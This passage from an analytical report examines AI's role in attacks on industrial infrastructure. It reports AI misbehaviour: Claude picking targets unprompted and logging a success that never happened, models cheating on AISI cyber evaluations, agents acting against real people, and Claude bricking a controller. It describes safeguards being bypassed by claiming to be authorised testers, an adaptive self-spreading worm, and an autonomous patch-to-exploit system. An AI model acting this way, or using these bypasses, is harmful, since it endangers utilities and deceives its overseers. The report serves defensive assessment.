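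It is also unclear how much the attackers cared about energy. The podcast episode *Inside the AI Hack That Hunted Taiwan's Energy Vulnerabilities* (Webster and Wiley, 2026) treats weaknesses in Taiwan's energy systems as a primary target. But Dream describes the energy companies as an expansion beyond the primary targets, and does not make clear whether a person or the software chose them. If the software did, this would resemble how Claude focused on the Monterrey gateway without being prompted.

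Reports also differ on how independent the agents were. ChinaTechNews' *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), a reprinted CNN story, calls the attack fully autonomous. Dream calls it "near-autonomous" and stresses that builders must do a lot of careful adjustment to make such a system work. Taiwan's digital ministry says hackers combined conventional methods with AI agents. These descriptions are compatible if people built and directed the operation and the agents ran each wave by themselves. CNA's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026) reports the ministry's statement that the affected bodies had "handled" the incident. Experts suspect Chinese hackers, but neither Taiwan nor Dream has confirmed this.

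The attackers built their system from Hermes and OpenClaw, two free, open-source agent frameworks that let a model use tools and remember its progress. The frameworks need a separate model to run. The developer of a commercial model can notice the activity and close the account, as Anthropic did in 2025, but there is no account to close if the attackers use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Whichever model the attackers used, they had to bypass its safeguards, and they did so by claiming to be authorised testers, a claim that had also worked on Claude in both earlier campaigns.

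### How far the evidence goes

The evidence for AI's role varies a great deal between these cases, and nearly everyone who published it sells something related.

| Case | Evidence that AI took part | Who published it, and their business |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Anthropic's own view of how the group used Claude | Anthropic, which sells Claude |
| ZionSiphon | invented file names and shallow code | Dragos and Nozomi, industrial monitoring; DomainTools, data on internet domains |
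| Monterrey | scripts and logs from the intruder's files | Gambit, a security start-up; Dragos |
| Taiwan | 1,395 files that the operation generated | Dream, AI-based security tools |

The Monterrey case provides some of the best evidence of AI use in a cyberattack. According to VPN Central's *Hackers used Claude AI to identify OT systems*, the recovered material included both scripts and logs of the intruder's exchanges with the models, so an investigator can match a program to the request that produced it. Anthropic and OpenAI could also compare the logs with their own records, and the account bans suggest that they found matching activity.

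Such logs are less useful for showing what happened to the victims, because a model may record a success that never happened, as Claude did in 2025. Investigators therefore need the victims' records too. Mexico's tax authority and its electoral institute both dismissed the reported breaches of their systems. Taiwan's government confirmed the attacks there and the use of agents, which makes Dream's account more credible.

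Logs also show little about the people involved. VPN Central attributes the Mexican campaign to a single attacker, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* attributes it to a small group, although both rely on Gambit. Logs also can't show what the same people would have managed without AI, so claims about time saved depend on comparisons with other intrusions.

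The only evidence that AI helped write ZionSiphon is the code itself. DomainTools finds the code's mix of convincing vocabulary and shallow engineering consistent with AI assistance, but does not treat this as proof, since a person who knew nothing about desalination might also invent file names. The case that AI wrote LazyWiper, one of the wipers from the Polish attack, has the same weakness.

Investigators learned about the Mexican and Taiwanese campaigns from the attackers' own files, and about the 2025 campaign because the attackers used a company's model while the company was monitoring its use. An attacker who ran an open-weight model privately and kept the files secure would leave neither kind of record. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent careless attackers and users of commercial models.

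## Tests of AI models on simulated and real industrial equipment

An attacker's files show what one group tried on one network. Researchers who test AI models directly can choose the target, record every step and repeat the attack with a newer model. Most use simulated networks that nobody defends, so their results are easier to compare with each other than with a real attack.

### The Cooling Tower range

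The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, has built cyber ranges (simulated networks for testing attacks). "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, and "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. In both, the model starts with access to the network and has to work out the attack on its own.

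*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* is AISI's study of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. On the corporate range, the average number of steps completed on the same budget rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On Cooling Tower, the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and the best run reached three.

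In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to complete the corporate range, in 3 of 10 attempts, but could not complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck on Cooling Tower's ordinary IT systems, so AISI cautioned that the failure did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking OT. The same caution applies to the earlier averages, because each step depends on the one before it and a model that stops at the second step is never tested on the fifth.

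Soon after that failure, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the corporate range in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the corporate range in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview is the only model AISI lists as having completed Cooling Tower.

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. But an attacker who can keep trying does not need a high rate. At 30 percent per attempt, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. This calculation suits a test range that researchers can reset, but on a real network the first failure may alert someone and make later attempts harder.

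### Token budgets and time horizons

AI models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or parts of words, and each test stops after a set number of them. According to AISI, raising this limit did little for older models, which lost track of what they had done and could not recover from mistakes. Newer models keep making progress when given more tokens. In AISI's study of seven models, each tenfold increase in the limit added roughly the same number of completed steps. Raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent. Opus 4.6, for example, went from 9.8 steps to about 16.

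An attacker can get this improvement with no extra skill and little money. A run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6 cost AISI roughly $85. A capable model can fail the same test if its token budget is too small. No tested model completed the corporate range with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, so AISI expects that it would have got further with a larger budget.

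AISI also measures progress with time horizons. It takes a set of short, self-contained hacking tasks, estimates how long a human expert needs for each, and finds the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, or growing about threefold a year. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or about sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

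AISI could no longer say by how much, because the models could complete nearly all of its tasks. Mythos Preview completed the six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The human times are also rough, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Its estimate for the whole corporate range rose from 14 hours in the first study to 20 in later posts. These limitations don't cast doubt on the direction of progress, but they make the doubling time less precise than a figure quoted to a tenth of a month suggests.

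Models are also close to completing the corporate range. By July 2026, the strongest American models averaged 28.5 of its 32 steps, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). By late October 2026, AISI had published no post devoted to how newer models do on Cooling Tower, its industrial range, so the main public figure for an industrial range came from a model that several others had since overtaken.

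Models can also get high scores by cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber evaluations. A model that takes a shortcut in the test environment shows some ingenuity, but the shortcut may not exist in a real plant.

### Networks with defenders

AISI's ranges contain no defenders or defensive software, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. They are also built with a route to the goal, which a well-run network might not have. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks after someone had given it access. Many water utilities' networks would fit that description, so this limitation is less reassuring for them than for a bank.

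Models do worse when they must avoid detection. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) describes eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. The tested systems completed a fair share of the attacks, but their results varied between repeated runs. They also triggered honeypots and left signs that a defender could have noticed.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* suggests that AI models are improving more slowly at stealth than at other attack skills. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from the autumn of 2026, scored 100 percent on simulated network attacks, up from 94 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that involved evading detection, Astra scored 52 percent and Sol scored 51 percent. Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

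*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested AI defenders on the same networks as an AI attacker. The defenders could fix weaknesses, watch for intrusions and respond during the attack. In a military scenario, the attacker took over all 16 machines when there were no defenders and none when they were present. In a corporate scenario, the defender slowed the attacker by a factor of three and cut the number of captured machines by 45 percent.

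According to the study's summary, defenders reduced the attacker's success to between 0 and 55 percent, but the summary omits a bad result from a smaller defending model. In the corporate scenario, that model detected the attacker ten times sooner than the larger one did. It then failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker captured 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. Early detection helped little without a competent response, so a vendor's monitoring product may do little for a utility that has nobody to act on the alerts.

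The setting also favoured the defenders. In one arrangement, a single AI defender had full administrative control of every machine and could change their settings within minutes. Few plant operators would allow that on a control network, where an unexpected change can stop the process. Several of the study's researchers work for Alias Robotics, which developed the smaller model, or for a company that sells cyber ranges, although the result for the smaller model was not favourable.

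### A real controller

The security company Forescout tested whether Claude could get an exploit to work on a physical device, which the ranges leave out. Its researchers had an exploit that let them run their own code on one PLC made by WAGO, and they asked Claude to adapt it to a similar WAGO PLC. Claude had the exploit, the second controller's firmware and a connection to the controller itself, and it could write and test programs.

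Claude crashed the controller fairly early. Making the controller run chosen code was much harder because, unlike a crash, which takes only a memory error, it requires knowing exactly how that controller model arranges its memory. Claude pursued wrong explanations and analysed unrelated code, filling several sessions before it found the cause. The researchers switched from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the more capable Opus 4.6 and told it to ask for help when it was unsure. They also pointed it to the flaw in the firmware and reverse-engineered parts of the firmware alongside it.

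With that help, Claude succeeded. The final stage cost $535.74 in Claude usage and took 8 hours and 32 minutes, in a session spread over several days. That cost excludes the earlier sessions and the researchers' time. Once Claude had got harmless test code to run, it needed only 12 minutes to write two programs that made the controller send messages over the network. So nearly all the effort went into getting code to run, which is specific to one model of controller.

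The researchers then asked for a program that would let them keep commanding the controller remotely. While testing versions of the program, Claude wrote to a part of memory that holds permanent data, and the controller never worked again.

Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI, and without destroying the device. The experiment had no comparison group, so it can't show whether that is true. It shows that a model could contribute to such work on closed industrial firmware with an expert correcting it. The test covered only one exploit on one extra device, and by the summer of 2026 Opus 4.6 was already well behind the best models on AISI's ranges. A stronger model would plausibly need less help, but the test doesn't show how much less.

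Destroying the controller is a setback for only some attackers. Someone who wants to stay hidden in a water plant for a year loses access and probably gives the intrusion away, but someone who wants to stop the pump has succeeded by accident. The intruders in Poland loaded corrupt firmware into substation equipment to make it useless. An AI agent that experiments on live controllers could therefore do harm well before it understands them.

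For now, few attackers are likely to use an exploit like this. Help Net Security reports that since at least March 2026, hackers have connected to exposed American controllers with the manufacturer's own configuration software, which requires no exploit. But running code on a controller can give attackers deeper control. In earlier research, Forescout used the original exploit in a scenario where an attacker overrides the safety system of a movable bridge. That took a great deal of expertise, and Forescout advised most organisations at the time not to give such attacks high priority, but it now thinks they should reconsider.

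### Plans for attacks

Frenos, an industrial security company, tested the planning of an attack separately from its execution. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company gave ten AI models information about possible targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked them to plan the steps needed to reach a set objective. Of the study's nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 were attempts at a complete attack plan.

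| Models | Complete plans, share of attempts |
|---|---|
| three best models | roughly 90 percent |
| strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2 percent |
| three models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9 to 31.9 percent |
| strongest American open-weight model | 5.2 percent |

An attempt counted as a success if the model produced a plan that led to the objective. Sabin does not report who or what judged the plans, or how strict the standard was. A figure like 90 percent depends heavily on both, because a plan can look complete to a reader and still require a program that is not installed. Oddly, three models in the frontier group did worse than a free one. They may have refused some requests, or planning may depend on something besides general ability. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't check either explanation.

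Even a good plan can easily fail on real equipment. If a plan has ten independent steps, each with a 90 percent chance of working, the whole plan works about 35 percent of the time. The chance for each step may be much lower than 90 percent. Claude's plan for the gateway at Monterrey was sensible but failed because of a password, and Sandworm's relay tool of 2016 failed because addresses were written backwards. An agent that can notice and correct such errors during an attack will succeed more often than this calculation implies, but Frenos tested only the plans.

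Frenos also gave the models information about the target. The intruders in Ukraine needed months to gather such information, so the models skipped the slowest part of an attack. However, industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected traffic, so even a plan that fails halfway could interrupt a service.

The low scores are no more reliable than the high ones. Harry Thomas, Frenos' co-founder, told Sabin that the researchers had used a fairly simple harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and keeps it on task, and that a better one could have raised the scores. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, ranked 18 models by their ability to attack a network. Claude Sonnet 5 came fifteenth, 67 points behind Mythos, but with an attack harness it performed about as well as Mythos.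 A ranking of models without such a harness may therefore be a poor guide to which of them an attacker could use.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Nobody can cut off an attacker who runs an open-weight model. Developers of commercial models therefore control access to a new capability only until open-weight models catch up, and defenders have roughly that long to prepare for it.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months, based on release dates, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released from January to September 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on AISI's short tasks as Opus 4.6, released that February. On the corporate range, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI gives less weight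 to the range results because it has only a few ranges.

Safeguards made little difference to these tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, sometimes refused a task, and the testers simply asked again.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. The costs below use the advertised prices for one full run on a range.

| Model | Cost of a 100-million-token run |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | about $85 |
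| GLM-5.2 | about $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 |

DeepSeek V4-Pro was cheap to run but got less far on the corporate range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not at the frontier of cyber ability. On the short tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek cost 28 cents per task and Opus cost $12.50. An attacker checking thousands of exposed devices for simple mistakes would care more about that price difference than about performance on the corporate range.

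AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July and planned to make downloadable later that month. It averaged 17 steps on the corporate range and completed it once in ten attempts. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps, so by this measure Kimi K3 was about five months behind, in the middle of AISI's estimate. Its one completion came a little over three months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the range.

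Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing difficult exploits. On 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, it never managed to run code of its choice, while the best American models did so for 20 on average. This gap protects infrastructure less than it might seem, because many exposed controllers accept commands from anyone or still have a default password. To attack them, a model needs skill at navigating a network more than skill at exploiting a modern browser.

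With a delay of 4 to 7 months after May 2026, an open-weight model would complete Cooling Tower between September and December. This timing is a guess, and AISI says its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the sudden jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

### The Toronto worm

NotPetya spread by fixed rules, so it could use only the weaknesses its makers had chosen. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues describe building a self-spreading program, or worm, that uses an open-weight model to work out a separate attack for each machine.

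The worm examines a machine for weaknesses, gets in and tries to gain full control. If one approach fails, it tries another. It then copies itself to the new machine and starts again from there. The model is small enough to run on a single GPU, so the worm installs a copy on any captured computer that has one. A captured device that is too weak to run the model, such as a small internet-connected gadget, sends its prompts to an infected computer that can. The attacker therefore pays nothing for each new infection, and there is no central server to shut down.

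Guan and colleagues ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated virtual network of 33 machines, each with a common weakness of the kind found in real companies. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 61.8 percent of the network. The longest chain of copies was seven generations. Guan and colleagues also report that the worm exploited 73.8 percent of the network, but 23.1 machines out of 33 is 70 percent. The 73.8 percent figure matches the share of identified weaknesses that the worm exploited.

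Earlier evaluators had dismissed models this small as too weak. These models lose track of passwords they found an hour earlier, write code with errors, and often lack the specialised knowledge to exploit a weakness they have correctly identified. Guan and colleagues compensated with a harness that splits the attack into phases, stores discoveries and supplies technical instructions when the model needs them. This fits Booz Allen's result and means that testing a small model with a plain harness can badly underestimate what it can do.

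The harness also let the worm exploit three flaws that became public in 2026, after the model's training had ended, by reading the published warnings about them. NotPetya relied on a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched three months before the attack. A worm that needs only days after a flaw is published would be ready before most office networks had installed the patch, and well before plants that may wait for the next planned shutdown to install it.

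*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) gives some independent support. In its experiments, open-weight models broke into simple targets and copied themselves there, and frontier models did so much more often. All the models and harnesses that succeeded were publicly available.

The Toronto experiment provides limited evidence about infrastructure. Every machine had a planted weakness, so the 61.8 percent figure does not estimate how much of a real network the worm would take over. The network also consisted of servers, workstations and small connected devices, with no industrial process attached. Controllers have no GPU, so a copy of the worm in a control network would have to keep getting instructions from an infected computer elsewhere. Segmentation from the office network would therefore block the worm's entry and also cut off instructions to any copy already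 inside. That copy would not need outside instructions if the plant had a powerful computer of its own, which is more likely as operators add AI systems to their control rooms.

The researchers contained the worm with network controls outside the virtual machines and did not design it to avoid detection. They left details out of the publication and restricted access to the code. Criminals would presumably try to make a version that is harder to detect, although a program that runs a language model on other people's GPUs is hard to hide.

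### From a test network to a working plant

These experiments cover different parts of an attack, and no single one covers the whole of it.

| Experiment | What the AI attacked | Furthest result | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling Tower | a simulated industrial network | completed in 3 of 10 runs | defenders and a real plant |
| WAGO controller | one physical controller | ran chosen code, with expert help | defenders and machinery to damage |
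| Frenos study | written information about targets | complete plans in about 90 percent of attempts | carrying out the plan |
| AI defenders | simulated company and military networks | no machines captured in some scenarios | a physical process |
| Toronto worm | 33 virtual machines | copied itself to 61.8 percent on average | an industrial process |

Multiplying these results together would not give a sound estimate of the chance of a successful attack on a plant, because they come from different models, some of which were obsolete within months. Small budgets and simple harnesses also lead to underestimates of what the models can do, while planted weaknesses and the absence of defenders lead to overestimates.

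One project used a more realistic target, a model water treatment plant that combines control computers with a physical process. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, operates the plant for CISA. Anthropic describes how the laboratory built a harness that let Claude turn plain-language instructions into chains of attack steps against the plant. The purpose was defensive, since engineers who can repeat the same attack after changing their defences can find out whether the change worked.

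No published test has measured whether an AI model can cause physical harm at a defended, working plant. An attacker would have to overcome staff who can operate valves by hand and an independent safety system, and would have to work out process settings that appear in no manual. Trying this on a plant that supplies a town would be irresponsible. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations, which is another reason to keep these experiments away from live equipment. A fairer test would use a full-scale rig with real controllers, pumps and safety shut-offs, and experienced operators on shift who don't know when the attack will come. It would be expensive, but it would measure a part of the risk that tests on office networks don't cover.

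## Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing: finding flaws faster than plants can fix them

Anthropic did not publicly release Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later completed AISI's industrial range. The company judged that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that nobody had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to the model so that they can fix flaws before attackers have similar tools. The participants soon found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them, and fixes take even longer to reach power stations and waterworks.

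### How a model finds a flaw

The CrowdStrike crash of 2024 happened because one part of the code expected 21 values and another supplied 20, which is the kind of mistake these models look for. A model reading such a program would note where data comes in from outside, because an attacker may be able to control that data. It might then notice a function that reads a twenty-first value without checking that there is one.

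At this stage the bug is only a guess, because a check elsewhere in the program may prevent the error. To test it, the model writes a file that should trigger the error and opens it in the program on an isolated computer. If nothing happens, the model reads more of the code, revises the guess and tries again. A crash confirms that the bug is real. The model or a person still has to work out whether an attacker could get such a file into the program, and whether the attacker could then do anything worse than crash it.

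Anthropic's harness has Claude map the code, start several copies of itself to search different parts, sort the findings and write reports. A separate tool identifies the parts of a program that an attacker would most likely target.

Mythos Preview's skill at finding bugs came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, and Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Other developers also want models that are good at coding, reasoning and autonomous work, so they will probably produce skilled bug-finders whether or not they intend to.

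### How many flaws, and how many fixes

Anthropic's first claims about Mythos Preview were hard to check. In April it said the model had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years and let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responded over TCP, the protocol behind most internet connections. OpenBSD's developers fixed it, but 99 percent of the flaws were still unaddressed in April, and Anthropic had not reported how many were genuine.

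Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, mostly in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic did not publish how many of the ten thousand flaws had been confirmed by outsiders.

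Anthropic published figures for open-source software, the free, shared code that most other software depends on. It used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 flaws and rated about a quarter of them as high or critical in severity.

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported them | 6,202 |
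| reviewers assessed them | 1,752 |
| reviewers found them to be real | 1,587 |
| reviewers agreed that they were high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reported them to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| maintainers patched them | 75 |

Six independent security firms did most of the reviewing. They found that nine in ten of the flaws they checked were real, but that the model had overrated the severity of almost a third of the real ones. Anthropic expects the 6,202 reports to yield nearly 3,900 confirmed serious flaws. This estimate assumes that the unchecked reports are as accurate as the checked ones, so it will be too high if reviewers started with the most convincing reports.

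Maintainers had patched only 14 percent of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The figure is low partly because many reports were recent, and the usual convention allows 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic also probably missed some patches released without an announcement. But it concedes that the low figure reflects a real problem too. Many maintainers are volunteers, they were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably leaves out flaws that were still unpatched, so it understates how long patching takes.

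Companies that fix their own code can move faster. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that uses a less capable public model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says they were faster largely because they didn't have to report the flaws to volunteers and wait.

The outside reviews and the unflattering patch count make the open-source figures fairly credible, even though Anthropic benefits commercially when people believe its models are powerful. Anthropic also changed its plans in response. In June, it promised in *Expanding Project Glasswing* to gradually shift support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the patches. In October, it acknowledged that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

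### Who got access

The partners Anthropic named at the launch were mostly large technology companies, such as Microsoft, Apple, Google and Nvidia. They also included security firms such as CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Starting with them was a sensible way to protect many people quickly, because one fix in Windows or Linux helps a huge number of users, including plants that run SCADA software on ordinary computers. But none of these partners is a water or power utility or is known for making PLCs.

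Industrial companies had good reason to object to an arrangement that left them out. The code inside a PLC is usually private, so a search of open-source projects covers only the open-source components it uses. The manufacturer has the rest of the source code and can search it much more easily than an outsider who must work backwards from the finished firmware, as Forescout's researchers did with the WAGO controller. Without access to the best model, a manufacturer would have to search its code with a weaker one while attackers waited for an equivalent of Mythos Preview.

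Anthropic widened access within two months. Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026) reports that around 150 more organisations joined in June, including communications operators and companies in other infrastructure sectors. Each first had to meet security requirements. Dragos also joined, and its chief technology officer, Lavender, writes in *Dragos Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing to Strengthen Security Across Critical Infrastructure* that the company will share what it learns about using AI for OT security with other defenders.

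On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) launched a separate effort, the Anthropic Cyber Mission, which has two parts. The Critical Infrastructure Defense Program provides models, on-site engineers and research on attackers to people who defend OT, starting with power grids, water systems and transport. OSS Scanner offers open-source projects free, regular scans by Anthropic's strongest models. *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) describes the infrastructure program as a way to combine Claude and Anthropic's engineers with the expertise of security companies.

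Eleven companies signed up to defend power and water systems, including CrowdStrike, the consulting firm PwC, and Hitachi, which makes grid equipment and trains (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*). Nozomi Networks, which had analysed the ZionSiphon malware, also joined the program and says it will help operators use AI safely and effectively.

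The October program therefore brought in companies that know industrial equipment, and offered help inside plants as well as a tool for finding bugs. That is closer to what a utility with no security staff needs, but on-site engineers can visit only a tiny fraction of America's 153,000 drinking water systems. Constantin also quotes a description of infrastructure as "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

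OpenAI introduced a comparable programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. It verifies the identity of security professionals and lets approved users do defensive work that the models' safeguards might otherwise block. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program does much the same for Anthropic's public models. Glasswing was stricter, since the public could not use Mythos Preview at all. Any such scheme needs reliable checks, because the intruders in Monterrey and Taiwan got past ordinary safeguards simply by claiming to be authorised testers.

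Restricting a model gives defenders time, but perhaps not enough for a plant. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, which gives defenders a head start of roughly 120 to 210 days. In that time, someone has to find the flaw and write the patch, and the plant has to install it. A web browser can update itself within days of a patch's release, but at many plants installation alone would take up the whole head start.

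### Why plants patch slowly

Installing a patch on a controller usually means restarting it, and it can't control any equipment while it restarts. A waterworks with a spare pump may be able to do this on a quiet night. A refinery or power station may have to wait for a planned shutdown, which can be a year or more away, because stopping and restarting the process is expensive and risky.

The owner also has to be sure that the controller will still work as before. A patch that delays a signal by a fraction of a second would not matter in an office but might trip a turbine. Careful owners test a patch on spare equipment first, if they have any. The rules are stricter for safety systems, because engineers approve a particular combination of hardware and software. Changing the software can mean repeating part of that assessment, so an owner may reasonably decide that a known flaw behind a firewall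 is less dangerous than an untested change to the emergency shutdown system.

Plants also have to wait before they receive anything to install. Mythos Preview found a flaw that would have let an attacker forge the digital certificates that prove a website's identity. The flaw was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library in billions of devices, and the library's developers patched it. But when a library like this is part of a device's firmware, the owner generally can't replace it separately. The device's manufacturer must put the corrected version into new firmware, test it and release it before the plant can start its own tests. If the manufacturer has gone out of business or stopped supporting the device, the flaw stays until someone replaces the hardware.

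### Turning patches into exploits

Attackers can also use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, by comparing the program before and after the update to see which lines changed and working out what was wrong with the old ones. Skilled people have done this for years. Software companies try to limit the danger by withholding technical details after a patch comes out, typically for around 45 days under the convention Anthropic follows. Withholding details helps much less if a model can work them out from the patch.

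Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, reports that attackers have automated this method. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) is the fullest news account. Google's researchers found a system called exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed. It was connected to several AI models, some commercial and some running on the operator's own machines. The system continuously compared versions of popular web applications before and after each patch, drafted an exploit when it found a likely flaw, and ran it without waiting for a person.

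The server also held data stolen from victims, so this was more than an experiment. Google did not disclose how many organisations the operator had successfully attacked (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Only two months earlier, Google had said it knew of no fully autonomous attack system in use against real targets.

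Nothing in these accounts connects exploit_agent with industrial equipment. Controllers would be harder for it to exploit than popular web applications, whose code is often public and which an attacker can run on any computer. Controller firmware is usually closed, and testing an exploit may require a physical device, like the one Claude destroyed in Forescout's experiment. But plants also run ordinary office software, and attackers often reach a control network through office systems.

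In an August case, attackers were using two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, before its maker knew about them. Within a day after the flaws became public, security researchers had used language models to produce working exploits. A campaign that began four days after disclosure, and probably also relied on models, hit hundreds of organisations. In one of them, the intruders took over the administrator account for the whole network within minutes.

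Attackers had also found the PaperCut flaws without a patch to guide them, and faster patching cannot prevent that kind of attack, which AI may make more common. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first case in which the company believed an attacker had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the flaw.

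### What a slow patch costs

Suppose a plant installs a patch 180 days after its release. This is the average wait at a plant that patches only during a yearly shutdown, if patches come out evenly through the year. The plant is exposed from the day an attacker has a working exploit until the day it installs the patch:

days exposed = days until the plant patches − days until an exploit exists

The plant is exposed for 120 days if the exploit takes 60 days to write, and for 179 days if it takes one. If the plant patches before the exploit exists, it is not exposed.

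| Plant patches after | Exposure if the exploit takes 60 days | Exposure if the exploit takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 120 days | 179 days |
| 90 days | 30 days | 89 days |
| 60 days | none | 59 days |
| 30 days | none | 29 days |

Faster exploits add 59 days to the slowest plant's exposure, making it about 50% longer, though that plant was already exposed for most of the period. An owner who patches within 30 days goes from no exposure to 29 days. A device that will never get a patch is exposed indefinitely in either case.

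Patching in 90 days instead of 180 would halve the exposure to an exploit that takes one day to develop. When exploits took 60 days, patching sooner than that had no benefit. With one-day exploits, each day cut from the patching delay reduces exposure by a day, until the delay is down to one day, which no working plant could achieve.

A plant's exposure also depends on how many flaws people find. If ten serious flaws a year affect its equipment and each leaves it exposed for 120 days, it has an average of 10 × 120 / 365, or 3.3, exploitable flaws at a time. One-day exploits raise this to 4.9. If AI also doubles the number of flaws found, the average rises to 9.8, and patching in 90 days would only bring it back to 4.9. For a slow plant, doubling discoveries therefore adds more exploitable flaws than the much larger change in how fast attackers write exploits.

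A doubling of vulnerability disclosures is realistic. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the monthly total across all kinds of software rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. The study behind those figures, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation.

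The calculation is too pessimistic in assuming that attackers write an exploit for every flaw. Google counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, already more than the 127 in all of 2025. But even if every month had brought only as many disclosures as January, those 141 would be about a third of one percent of the total. Some exploitation goes unnoticed, but the true share is probably still small. A plant that could tell in advance which few flaws attackers would use could leave most patches until the next shutdown. But one-day exploits leave little time to find out, and cheaper exploits may lead attackers to use flaws that weren't worth exploiting before.

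### Whether AI favours defenders

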